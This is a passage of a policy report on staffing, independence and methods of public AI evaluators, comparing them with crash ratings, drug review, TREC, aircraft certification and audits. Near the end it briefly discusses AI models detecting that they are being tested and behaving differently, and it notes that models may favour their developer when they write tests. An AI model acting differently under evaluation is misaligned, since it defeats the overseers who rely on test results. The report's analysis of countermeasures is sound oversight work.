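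The institute could probably afford to pay somewhat more. If 100 technical staff all earned £145,000, their salaries and pension contributions would cost about £17 million, or about a quarter of the institute's £66 million annual budget. Doubling their salaries would add £14.5 million. That would help the institute compete with ordinary technology firms but not with the largest offers from AI developers, so it would still depend on people who value the work itself.

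Enough such people have come forward for the institute to grow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. Its success is a reason to doubt that low pay alone causes the shortage, but a less prestigious body may not be able to repeat it. The institute can offer access to unreleased models and direct contact with the prime minister's office, which a hospital regulator looking for someone to test X-ray software cannot.

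### What the micro1 pay data measure

Esposito and Zhang have pay data on many more people, though not on government evaluators. They studied more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who do AI training and evaluation tasks through micro1. They compare each person's hourly pay on the platform with their self-reported earnings in their main job.

The platform paid people 15 to 25 per cent more, on average, than their main jobs did. The premium was 35 to 50 per cent for people doing the hardest tasks with the scarcest credentials, and close to zero for routine work. An engineer who earned $80 an hour in their main job would make $92 to $100 at the average premium and $108 to $120 at the highest. The 28-point gap between the hardest and easiest quarters of tasks remained after Esposito and Zhang allowed for profession, credentials and experience, and it was still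 large when they also allowed for how long each task took.

The average premium is weak evidence of scarcity, because a main job often comes with a pension, paid holidays and some security, which freelance work usually lacks. If those benefits are worth 20 per cent of pay, most or all of the average premium disappears. The gap between hard and easy tasks is better evidence, because both kinds of work are on the same platform. But it measures only the price of professional judgement in four fields, and the data do not cover the engineers who build test environments or the researchers who draw out a model's full ability.

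Esposito and Zhang call the people who can write the hardest test questions the "evaluative 1%". These people know their profession deeply, can handle cases that no rule covers, understand how AI systems fail, and can design a valid test. The label reflects Esposito and Zhang's opinion of how rare that combination is. They assume that ability is skewed, with a few very capable people at the top, and do not count how many professionals meet all four requirements.

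Esposito also has an interest in the conclusion, since he is micro1's chief economist and the company can charge more for expert judgement if buyers believe it is scarce. The company's page for *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists him in that post alongside its chief executive, Ansari. The paper predicts that 5 to 7 per cent of labour will go to this kind of work in the long run. In *Human data will be a $1 trillion/year market* (Ansari, 2026), the chief executive argues that annual spending on human data could pass $1 trillion.

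The detailed pay study was still in preparation in May 2026, so outsiders cannot easily check the results. It is plausible that micro1 pays more for harder tasks. Its commercial interest gives more reason to doubt the larger claim that the scarcity is permanent and that money can do little to shorten the training.

### Faster hiring and the American cap

British law normally requires civil service jobs to go to the best candidate in a fair and open competition. This can be too slow for AI researchers, who are used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, therefore tried "class approvals" with UK AISI. It approves a type of job in advance, and the institute can then appoint people to those jobs without asking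 about each one.

The institute still has to interview candidates about their technical skills and behaviour, and report the appointments. The commission publishes the more senior ones. All 15 appointments on the 2025 list were temporary and approved for 24 months. If every technical post at the institute had a 24-month term and none were renewed, the institute would have to replace about 50 people a year to stay the same size.

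The commission considers the pilot a success and has extended the method to other organisations. UK AISI's growth is consistent with that judgement. But the commission is assessing its own scheme and gives no figures for how much faster hiring became or how well the recruits performed.

In the United States, Representative Obernolte's bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" the testing centre could hire. Roll Call reports that he withdrew his amendment to remove the limit after acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear. Some limit is defensible, because special hiring powers can let managers favour people they know. But the bill would set the limit in statute, so the centre would need Congress to change it.

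Britain also limits the number of exceptional appointments, but the commission raised the department's allowance once the institute had shown it was following the rules. Congress could copy this by setting a low initial cap and letting an outside official raise it each year. The centre's budget might limit hiring more than the cap would. If each expert cost $300,000 a year including overheads, employing 66 of them would use nearly all of the bill's proposed $20 million.

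### Secondments, courses and certificates

A secondment lends an employee to another organisation for a fixed time, and the employee usually returns afterwards. The British competition regulator, for example, borrowed 12 lawyers from private law firms for five to eight months each, according to the commission's 2025 list. A public AI evaluator could similarly borrow radiologists from hospitals or statisticians from universities. Their employers wouldn't lose them permanently, and the evaluator would need their expertise only while writing and checking the relevant tasks.

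Fellowships can bring in people earlier in their careers, but there is little evidence that those people stay on as public evaluators. A fellowship programme could test its value by publishing how many fellows still work in evaluation three years later, and for whom. People who leave government can still help train others. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes a former senior adviser at UK AISI who now runs research programmes at a US nonprofit and mentors AI safety researchers in both countries.

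University courses are probably most useful when they teach a quickly learned skill to people who already have one that takes much longer to learn. It is much quicker to teach a radiologist how to design a test than to teach an engineer radiology. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 radiologists understand how AI systems fail, and that 40 of those 200 can also design a valid test. Teaching test design to the other 160 would increase the number of qualified evaluators fivefold. These figures are invented, but they show how a combination of skills can be rare even when each missing skill can be taught.

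In the same session in which it approved Obernolte's bill, the committee also approved one requiring the National Science Foundation to support training in AI. According to Roll Call's summary, the bill aims to develop a workforce that can *build* trustworthy AI systems. Much of that training would also be useful to evaluators. But unless the programme set aside places for evaluation or required a period of public service, many graduates would probably go to the companies that pay most. The training would also take years to produce experienced staff.

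A professional certificate could help a hospital that cannot judge a tester's ability itself. To be useful, the exam would have to include practical work, such as finding leaked answers in a dataset or explaining why two scores do not really differ. A compulsory certificate could exclude talented outsiders, and it would quickly become outdated if it tested knowledge of particular models. A voluntary certificate with an expiry date would carry less risk.

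Britain has begun planning a profession of AI assurance, meaning services that check whether an AI system works as claimed and manages its risks. In September 2025 the government proposed a group of experts and organisations to draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills required. These could later become the basis for certifying or registering individuals. The plan could make evaluators easier to compare, but it would do less to increase their number because certification does not itself provide training.

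### Moving between government and AI companies

Many of the people best able to test an AI model have worked for a company that builds one. According to the AI Security Institute's profile, Leung used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and other senior scientists led teams there and at Google DeepMind. Such people know how developers work and where problems are likely to be, but they may also have friends at their former employer or own shares in it.

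Shares are the easier problem to solve, though selling them can be expensive. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The New York Times reports that the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. A $10,000 stake that grew at the same rate would become $2.25 million, though new share issues would reduce this. Strictly requiring recruits to sell their shares protects the institute's credibility but will put some of them off.

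Another option is to keep former employees away from tests of their old company's models. This would be simple in a large organisation, but a team of about 100 might have to exclude the person who understands the model best from the test. The institute could instead let former employees help design the test and have colleagues without those ties score it and approve the report.

A future job can influence an evaluator as much as a past one. Someone on a two-year contract has to think about the next employer almost from the start, and AI developers offer some of the best-paid jobs. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer could be reluctant to publish a result that embarrasses it, although developers might also want to hire someone known for finding serious flaws. There is no good evidence on which effect is stronger.

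DSIT can impose waiting periods and other conditions on senior officials' next jobs, and it publishes its decisions. For example, it set conditions for a government chief technology officer who left in December 2025 to become a self-employed consultant. A long unpaid waiting period would make recruitment even harder. Six months' paid leave for 50 people a year, at an average salary of £105,000, would cost about £2.6 million in salaries, or 4 per cent of UK AISI's budget. The institute would pay less than this because some leavers would go to universities or other parts of government.

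Such rules also matter for people who oversee public research but don't test models themselves. Matt Clifford resigned in September 2026 as chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious science, because of a role at Anthropic. According to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026), the chair of a parliamentary committee said questions about conflicts of interest remained.

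### Can AI design the tests?

Evaluators already automate some of their work. UK AISI's red team uses an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts, and language models grade answers and search long records for mistakes. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether AI agents could design a whole evaluation.

Zhang and colleagues gave nine AI agents three hours each to build a test of at least 100 automatically graded questions covering coding, office work and reasoning. Each agent could spend $100 on running itself and another $100 on trial runs, and could see some existing benchmarks and the scores of four models. The researchers then froze each test, ran it on 13 models and compared the results with 14 established benchmarks, eight of which they had hidden from the agents.

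They used two measures. The first, order agreement, is the share of model pairs that the agent's new test ranked in the same order as an established benchmark. Random guessing would get about 50 per cent. The second, the concordance score, also requires the scores themselves to match, and 100 means a perfect match. If a benchmark gives three models 40, 50 and 60 per cent and the agent's test gives them 80, 85 and 90, the order agreement is 100 per cent but the concordance score is only about 5.

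| Who built the test | Order agreement (%) | Concordance score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 74.9 | 22.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.6 | 18.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.5 | 22.8 |
| People, sampling public questions | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| Fable 5.1 | 67.8 | 22.0 |
| Opus 5 | 64.9 | 21.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.7 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.5 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.3 | 17.0 |

The ninth agent, Fable 5, is missing from the table because its test was so expensive that it used up the assessment budget before all the models had finished.

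The best tests ordered about 75 per cent of pairs correctly. The practical maximum was about 91 per cent, because the established benchmarks order some pairs differently from one another. For the human method in the table, people chose 16 public sources of questions and decided how many to take from each, and a computer then drew 120 at random. When Zhang and colleagues compared results on the same models, only four of the eight agents beat this method on order, though seven beat it on concordance. Each agent had only one attempt, so differences of a few points may be luck.

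The low concordance scores matter more to many buyers than the rankings. Agent-built tests, like Ndzomga's shortened benchmarks, are better for shortlisting products than for measuring how often a product fails.

The agents did some of the work of a competent evaluator. They corrected wrong answers, added harder problems when the first ones were too easy for the models, and changed time-consuming tasks after trial runs. Some finished tests still cut models off before they had answered. In the test built by Grok 4.7, six of the 20 office-work questions carried almost all the weight. An experienced statistician would probably have spotted that in a few minutes.

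Three hours and $200 is very little for designing an evaluation, and newer models are already available, so agents can probably do better now. A public evaluator could commission 100 attempts for $20,000 and have experts improve the best one. But to choose the best one, the experts would need something to compare the tests with. Zhang and colleagues had established benchmarks for this, mostly designed by people. A test for a new danger has no such reference, so people would have to judge whether its tasks represent the danger.

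People also have to decide which errors matter most, obtain evidence from outside the computer, such as a biopsy result, and take responsibility for the conclusion. Conflicts of interest also remain. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 built tests in this study and were also among the models tested. An evaluator that relied on one company's AI to write its questions could unintentionally favour that company's products. It could check for this by having models from several developers write separate tests and seeing whether each model's test ranked its own developer's systems unusually high.

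## What do crash tests, drug review and other public testing show?

Governments have supervised the testing of cars, medicines, aircraft, search software and company accounts for decades, and advocates of public AI testing often cite these systems as models. Companies still do much of the work themselves. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, drug companies run their own trials, and Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates the contrast between AI developers and carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and drug companies, which it says cannot simply vouch for their own products. The systems differ mainly in how much the public authority controls and how much it can see.

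| | Car crash ratings | Drug review | Text retrieval (TREC) | Aircraft certification | Company audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Companies, through trial costs and fees; taxpayers pay part of the review | Taxpayers; participants cover their own costs | The manufacturer; taxpayers fund the regulator | The audited company; a levy on public companies funds the oversight board |
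| Who tests | Laboratories working for the government | The company; the regulator judges the data | Participants run their systems; government assessors judge the results | Largely the manufacturer's staff | An audit firm; the board rechecks some audits |
| Who picks the sample | The government | The company, under a plan the regulator can reject | The government | The manufacturer, with the regulator's agreement | The auditor picks the transactions; the board picks the audits |
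| Compulsory? | No, but the rating label is | Yes, before sale | No | Yes, before passenger flights | Yes, for public companies |
| What is published | Ratings, procedures and test reports | Reviews of approved drugs | Data, methods and papers | The certificate, but little of the safety analysis | Audit opinions and inspection reports |
| On failure | A low rating; sales continue | No approval | A low score | No certificate until the fault is fixed | A public finding, sometimes a fine |

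### Crash ratings

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has rated new cars since the late 1970s through its New Car Assessment Program. *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issues statement about New Car Assessment Program* describes three crash tests, one frontal and two side, and an assessment of how easily the vehicle rolls over. NHTSA combines the results into a rating of one to five stars. The frontal crash takes place at 35 miles an hour, 5 more than the federal standards of the 1970s required. Because crash energy rises with the square of the speed, the rating test involved about 36 per cent more energy than the test those standards required.

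NHTSA usually buys its test cars from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer cannot supply a specially strengthened one. Its testing budget is fixed, and it gives priority to models that are new, redesigned or likely to sell well. A manufacturer that wants a rating for another model can pay for the car, but NHTSA still controls the test. For the 2025 model year, the agency chose 37 models to test. NHTSA says these tests, together with earlier results for models that had not changed significantly, covered about 87 per cent of new vehicles. The Data Rescue Project's *New Car Assessment Program* (2025) notes that every new vehicle must carry a label with its ratings at the point of sale.

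The ratings have some connection with survival in real crashes. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, studied head-on crashes between cars whose drivers wore seat belts. When two cars of equal weight collided, the driver of a car with a good score was 20 to 25 per cent less likely to die than the driver of a car with a poor score. Makers of high-scoring cars may also have been more careful about features the test did not measure, so the measured features may not explain the whole difference. Still, comparing scores with real outcomes is the right kind of check on a test. An AI evaluator could compare the scores of X-ray products with the number of pneumonia cases that hospitals using them later miss.

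Manufacturers change their designs in response to ratings, though sometimes too narrowly. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private body funded by insurers, began testing crashes that involve only the front corner on the driver's side. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had its top rating for the driver's side. Only one would have earned the top rating. Some manufacturers had strengthened the side that the institute tested and left the other weaker. The institute then began rating the passenger's side as well.

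Crash ratings also saturate. By the late 2000s most new cars were earning four or five stars, and NHTSA made the programme harder from the 2011 model year.

### Drug review and user fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves nearly all drug testing to the companies. A company pays for its trials, recruits the doctors who run them and submits the results. The FDA can stop a trial from starting, advises on its design, inspects trial sites and reanalyses data on individual patients. Since 1962 companies have had to show that a drug works, not only that it is safe.

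The FDA's most valuable power may be its right to see the trials that went badly. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the versions in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of these. Of the other 36, journals had published three in line with the FDA's judgement and 11 in a form that made the drug look effective. The remaining 22 had not been published. As a result, 94 per cent of the published trials appeared successful, while the FDA had judged only 51 per cent of all 74 positive. Both the files and the articles reported trials run by the same company staff, so requiring complete results removed much of the bias without changing who did the testing.

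A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies for reviews. Companies now pay more than $4 million for an application with new clinical data, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. In return for the fees, the agency agreed to deadlines, and it used the money to hire reviewers. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office. The fees and deadlines began together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

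The effect on safety is less clear. The same report found that companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, six of the 193 new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees (3.1 per cent) and nine of the 259 approved in the next eight years (3.5 per cent). One fewer withdrawal in the later period would have made the rates almost equal, so these totals don't establish whether the fees made approved drugs less safe.

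*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later or to receive a serious new warning. FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion. If the finding is right, the deadline is a more likely cause than the source of the reviewers' funding, because a reviewer paid from taxes would face the same time pressure. Executive Order 14409 limits early access to AI models to 30 days, which could create similar pressure even though developers pay no fee.

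### What TREC cost and returned

NIST started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992 for researchers who build search software. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) reports that TREC's first collection held about 750,000 documents, compared with about 12,000 in the largest public collection in common use before then.

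Each year NIST gives participants a set of documents and a list of questions. Participants run their own systems and return the documents that seem most relevant to each question. NIST's assessors then judge which ones are relevant. At 30 seconds a document, one person would need 6,250 hours to judge all 750,000 for a single question, so assessors read only the documents that participants ranked highest and count the rest as irrelevant. This makes the test practical, but a later system can lose marks for finding a relevant document that no earlier system had found.

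Rowe and colleagues did their study under contract to NIST. They used *contingent valuation*, which means asking people directly what something is worth to them. The survey had 404 respondents, but the calculation used only the 93 in the United States, 28 of them at companies. Rowe and colleagues added up the benefits for these respondents' organisations, then made a higher estimate by extending the results to similar organisations that had not replied.

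| 1991–2009, in 2009 dollars | Respondents' organisations | Extended to others |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $105 million | $153 million |
| Benefits, discounted to 1991 at 7 per cent a year | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Costs, discounted in the same way | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Benefit per dollar | $3.35 | $5.07 |

Before discounting, TREC cost its public funders about $29 million, or $1.5 million a year. That annual cost is less than a fifth of the American AI testing centre's maximum budget for fiscal 2026.

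The benefit figures are much less certain than the cost figures. Respondents did not have to pay the sums they named, and almost all of them had used TREC's data, so people who found it useless are probably missing. They also had to guess what their work would have cost without TREC. Still, even on the lower estimate, costs would exceed benefits only if respondents had overstated TREC's value more than threefold. The ratio also leaves out the benefits to search engine users. Rowe and colleagues estimate that TREC saved American internet users up to 3.15 billion hours between 1999 and 2009, but this depends on researchers' opinions of how much search had improved and how much of that was due to TREC.

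The TREC study is good evidence that shared test data can repay a small public investment, but it gives little help in predicting the return on the next dataset. NIST reports an average return of 47 to 1 across 16 studies of its research programmes, but it selected those programmes because they seemed to have affected industry, so other public tests may not do as well.

Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC mattered less for web search from the early 2000s because its collections were much smaller than those search companies used. But TREC's low stakes were an advantage. It limits participants' use of their scores in advertising, and Rowe and colleagues found that researchers openly discussed where their systems had failed. NIST's newer AI Technology Evaluation names the models on its leaderboard, which is more useful to buyers but gives developers more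 reason to optimize for the score and less reason to discuss their failures.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, but it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking. These employees act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays their salaries. Delegation gives the FAA access to people who know the aircraft well and saves it from hiring thousands of engineers, but it works only if those people tell the FAA what they know.

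In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

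The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces how important facts failed to reach the FAA:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
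- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". One of the authorised employees agreed.
- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later the FAA approved Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who approved the removal did not know about the redesign.

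In a Boeing survey from the same year, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied had felt "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so readers might suspect a political slant, but its main documents come from Boeing. The report's central conclusion is also supported by a 2021 audit from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The audit found that the arrangement did not make the authorised employees independent enough, and that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Stricter compliance with the existing rules would therefore not have been enough to prevent the failure.

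Using government staff would not have solved everything either. The House committee describes FAA managers overruling their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. The Senate Commerce Committee later found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how pilots react to an MCAS failure. Those tests were part of the work to return the aircraft to service.

Boeing has since changed how it manages the authorised employees. In 2024 an expert panel required by Congress concluded in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the company could still punish these employees through their salary or their place in the order for temporary layoffs. An AI developer's safety staff would have the same problem if a government relied on them to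 report against their employer.

The FAA has been more careful about returning a different power, the right to declare each finished aircraft safe to fly. It took this over for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that Boeing and government inspectors did the final checks in alternate weeks from September 2025, and that the FAA handed the work back in July 2026 because the two were reaching similar findings. Comparing results before delegating is sensible, but the comparison would have been stronger if both sides had separately checked the same aircraft, since inspectors who check different aircraft can report similar numbers of faults while missing different ones.

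### Company audits

Public companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and must publish a report on each inspection. It counts an audit as a failure if the auditor gave its opinion without enough evidence.

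The failure rate for the four biggest firms, which audit companies worth about 80 per cent of the US stock market, rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 16 per cent in 2021 and 26 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024 (Thomson Reuters, *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*, 2025). It fell again to 8 per cent in 2025 (Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026). Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent in a single year, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

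The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the inspections became more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the four firms' final reports were dated up to two months apart, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. The post describes this explanation as speculation. But the two next-largest firms had started improving before the new members arrived, with BDO's failure rate falling from 86 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2024, so some of the improvement may well be real.

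Outsiders cannot settle the question because inspectors choose most audits based on apparent risk. If they choose easier cases one year, the failure rate falls even though nobody's work has improved. The board already picks some audits at random, and publishing those results separately would give a fairer comparison between years. An AI testing centre could do the same by keeping part of its programme random, whatever its current priorities.

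A failed audit also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Only one of the 312 audits that the board inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts, according to *PCAOB Inspection Reports* by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body. That is some reassurance, though errors that nobody found would not have been corrected.

Better evidence that inspection helps comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries barred the board's inspectors, so the board could inspect some of these companies' auditors but not others that were otherwise similar. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that even a small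 chance of inspection can improve work that the client pays for.

Audit firms must not be able to predict which audits will be inspected. KPMG, one of the four biggest firms, hired staff from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its employees then revised the records of some of those audits. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty over this and cheating on internal training exams. AI benchmarks have a similar problem when test questions leak into a model's training data, because the model's score can then overstate its ability.

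### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI models change after release, and developers can also change a model's instructions, tools or safeguards without changing the model itself. Cars and aircraft change too, but more slowly. NHTSA carries a crash rating forward only if the new year's car has no significant changes. Judging whether changes are significant can be hard. Boeing, for example, certified the 737 MAX as the twelfth variation on a 1967 design. The inspector general found that the FAA's guidance did not deal properly with new technology in old models and recommended updating the rule. That recommendation is still open.

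A single approval before release is therefore a poor model for AI. An evaluator could run a short automated test on every update and a full evaluation less often. For a product updated weekly, a full evaluation of every update would cost about $4.7 million a year, using the earlier example's price of $90,000 each. Weekly short tests at a hypothetical $5,000 each, plus four full evaluations a year, would cost $620,000. The evaluator should use the short test results to decide when a full evaluation is due, because a developer's description of an update may be as misleading as Boeing's description of MCAS.

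Drug review works because a drug has a stated purpose. A trial can enrol people with one disease, give half of them the drug and compare how many recover in each group. X-ray software also has a stated purpose, so a regulator could require comparable evidence before hospitals rely on it. A general chatbot may be used for anything from writing code to giving medical advice, so no trial can show that it works in general. Doctors do prescribe approved drugs for other conditions, often with weaker evidence, and almost every use of a general model would be like this. An evaluator can still test the model for a specific use or danger. Combining those results into something like a five-star rating would hide more than it does for cars, since a model that resists hackers well may still give inaccurate medical advice.

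Star ratings also depend on buyers caring about the result. A car's crash rating mainly concerns its occupants, who are often the buyer's own family. If criminals use an AI model to break into computer networks, most of the victims will be people who never bought the model, and a customer might prefer the more capable and more dangerous product. Public ratings could work well for the accuracy of X-ray software, but they are unlikely to control dangers to third parties without some power to stop or restrict a release.

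Unlike a drug, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did. Buying the product anonymously, as NHTSA does, prevents a developer from supplying a special version, but the ordinary version could still detect unusual questions. Audit inspectors partly avoid this problem by examining work that the auditor has already finished. An AI evaluator could likewise draw a random sample from records of real use, with users' permission and personal details removed. The model could not have changed its behaviour for an inspection that nobody had yet arranged. This method finds common failures better than rare catastrophic ones, and only after release, so it cannot replace testing a dangerous model before release.

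Crash tests and drug trials also measure fairly stable things. Hitting a wall at 35 miles an hour is the same test every year, and a drug that lowered blood pressure in 1995 will probably still do so. But even an unchanged AI model can do more with better tools or more computing power, so evaluators will have to date their results and repeat the most important tests. TREC produced new tests every year at modest cost, which suggests that regular renewal is practical where evaluators can obtain data cheaply. It looks less practical for cyber ranges that take months to build.

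The power to choose samples and demand information carries over to AI better than approval procedures do. NHTSA can choose a car without asking its maker, and the FDA can demand a company's unfavourable trial results. Neither power depends on the product staying the same or having only one use. An AI evaluator that could choose any released model, vary its tests without notice and require the developer's unfavourable results would avoid several of the failures in these older systems, even if the developer still ran many of the tests. Most of today's AI testing bodies can choose among products on open sale and vary their tests, as far as the terms of service allow, but they have no power to demand unfavourable results from developers.

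## How can evaluators stay independent of both companies and governments?

An evaluator can be independent of the company it tests and still depend on a government that pays its staff, chooses its subjects or withholds its reports. It helps to assess independence separately for five kinds of control.

| Control over | What the evaluator needs to be able to do | An evaluator without it |
|---|---|---|
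| Target | Test any system it considers important | UK AISI, which needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased closed model |
| Methods | Set the tasks and the scoring | Kenya's institute in the joint exercise on AI agents |
| Resources | Keep its money, computing and model access until the work ends | A researcher using credits that a developer can withdraw |
| Publication | Release its findings unedited | The Arlington red team, whose report the US government never released |
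| Continuity | Repeat the test on next year's models | A university project that ends with its grant |

### The PAAI framework

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, by Adan and colleagues, turns these kinds of control into a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power has two parts. *Design authority* is the right to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. *Infrastructure authority* is control over the computing, data, money and model access the work needs. Access concerns the terms on which others provide those resources, and adequacy concerns whether the test is rigorous and suits the setting where people will use the system. Independence is the ability to choose a target, run the test, publish the results and keep going without needing anyone's approval.

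Someone who writes tasks for another institute's scoring system has a say in the content of a test but not in what counts as a failure. Combining the two parts of power gives four situations:

| | Controls the resources | Does not control the resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls the design** | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| **Does not control the design** | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

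Adan and colleagues searched public documents for African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025 and found twelve that met their criteria. They classed four as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence. Only two gave African evaluators high independence. In one, the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI studied how much recorded speech a system needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A foundation grant paid for about 20 GPU hours, less than 1 per cent of the 9,000 in the earlier illustration of testing open models. In the other, South African universities labelled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages, using their own computers, cloud services they paid for, and volunteers.

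Masakhane, a pan-African research community, had less control when it built Uhura, a test of science knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages. It designed the test but ran it on OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services, with free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published independently, but either company could have ended the team's access, so PAAI rates the project as partially independent.

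Computing power was not always the obstacle. A Barcelona team needed only a single ordinary graphics card to run a study that used fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. The paper lists ten African clinicians and researchers as co-authors for collecting images, but credits none of them with design or analysis.

Across the twelve projects, those with African control of the design were at most partly independent unless African evaluators also controlled the resources. Two facts weaken the evidence that controlling resources makes evaluators more independent. First, PAAI defines independence partly as the ability to run and repeat tests, which requires resources, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. Second, the two highly independent teams worked with models they had trained themselves or adapted from existing ones, whereas a team testing a company's closed model cannot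 control access to it, however well funded the team is. Some of the difference in independence may therefore come from what the teams chose to test.

PAAI counts a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder can't take the money back at will, but counts company credits as only partly the evaluator's. This distinction makes sense for a single project, but over several years a foundation can end the work by declining to renew a grant, just as a company can. All twelve projects depended on time-limited resources, and none documented a permanent team with its own computing and a mandate lasting several years.

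### Three joint exercises

Adan and colleagues examined the three joint exercises that the international network of testing institutes has published, to see whether the same division appears among governments. The exercises were a pilot in November 2024, tests of ten languages and of cybersecurity in February 2025, and tests of AI agents in July 2025. The table shows how many times each institute had each role. The pilot's report names only its three leaders, so it may leave out work by other institutes.

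| Institute | Led | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew between February 2025, when its staff labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and July, when they also wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Only one other institute outside the leadership contributed new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, and nothing in the reports gives Kenya the right to run them again. Kenya was one of four institutes outside the leadership that contributed substantially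 to the design of the July exercise, and the only one of the four with no record of running models.

National income doesn't fully explain this, because Canada has no record of running models either. Canada and Kenya may both have preferred to specialise in translation and analysis.

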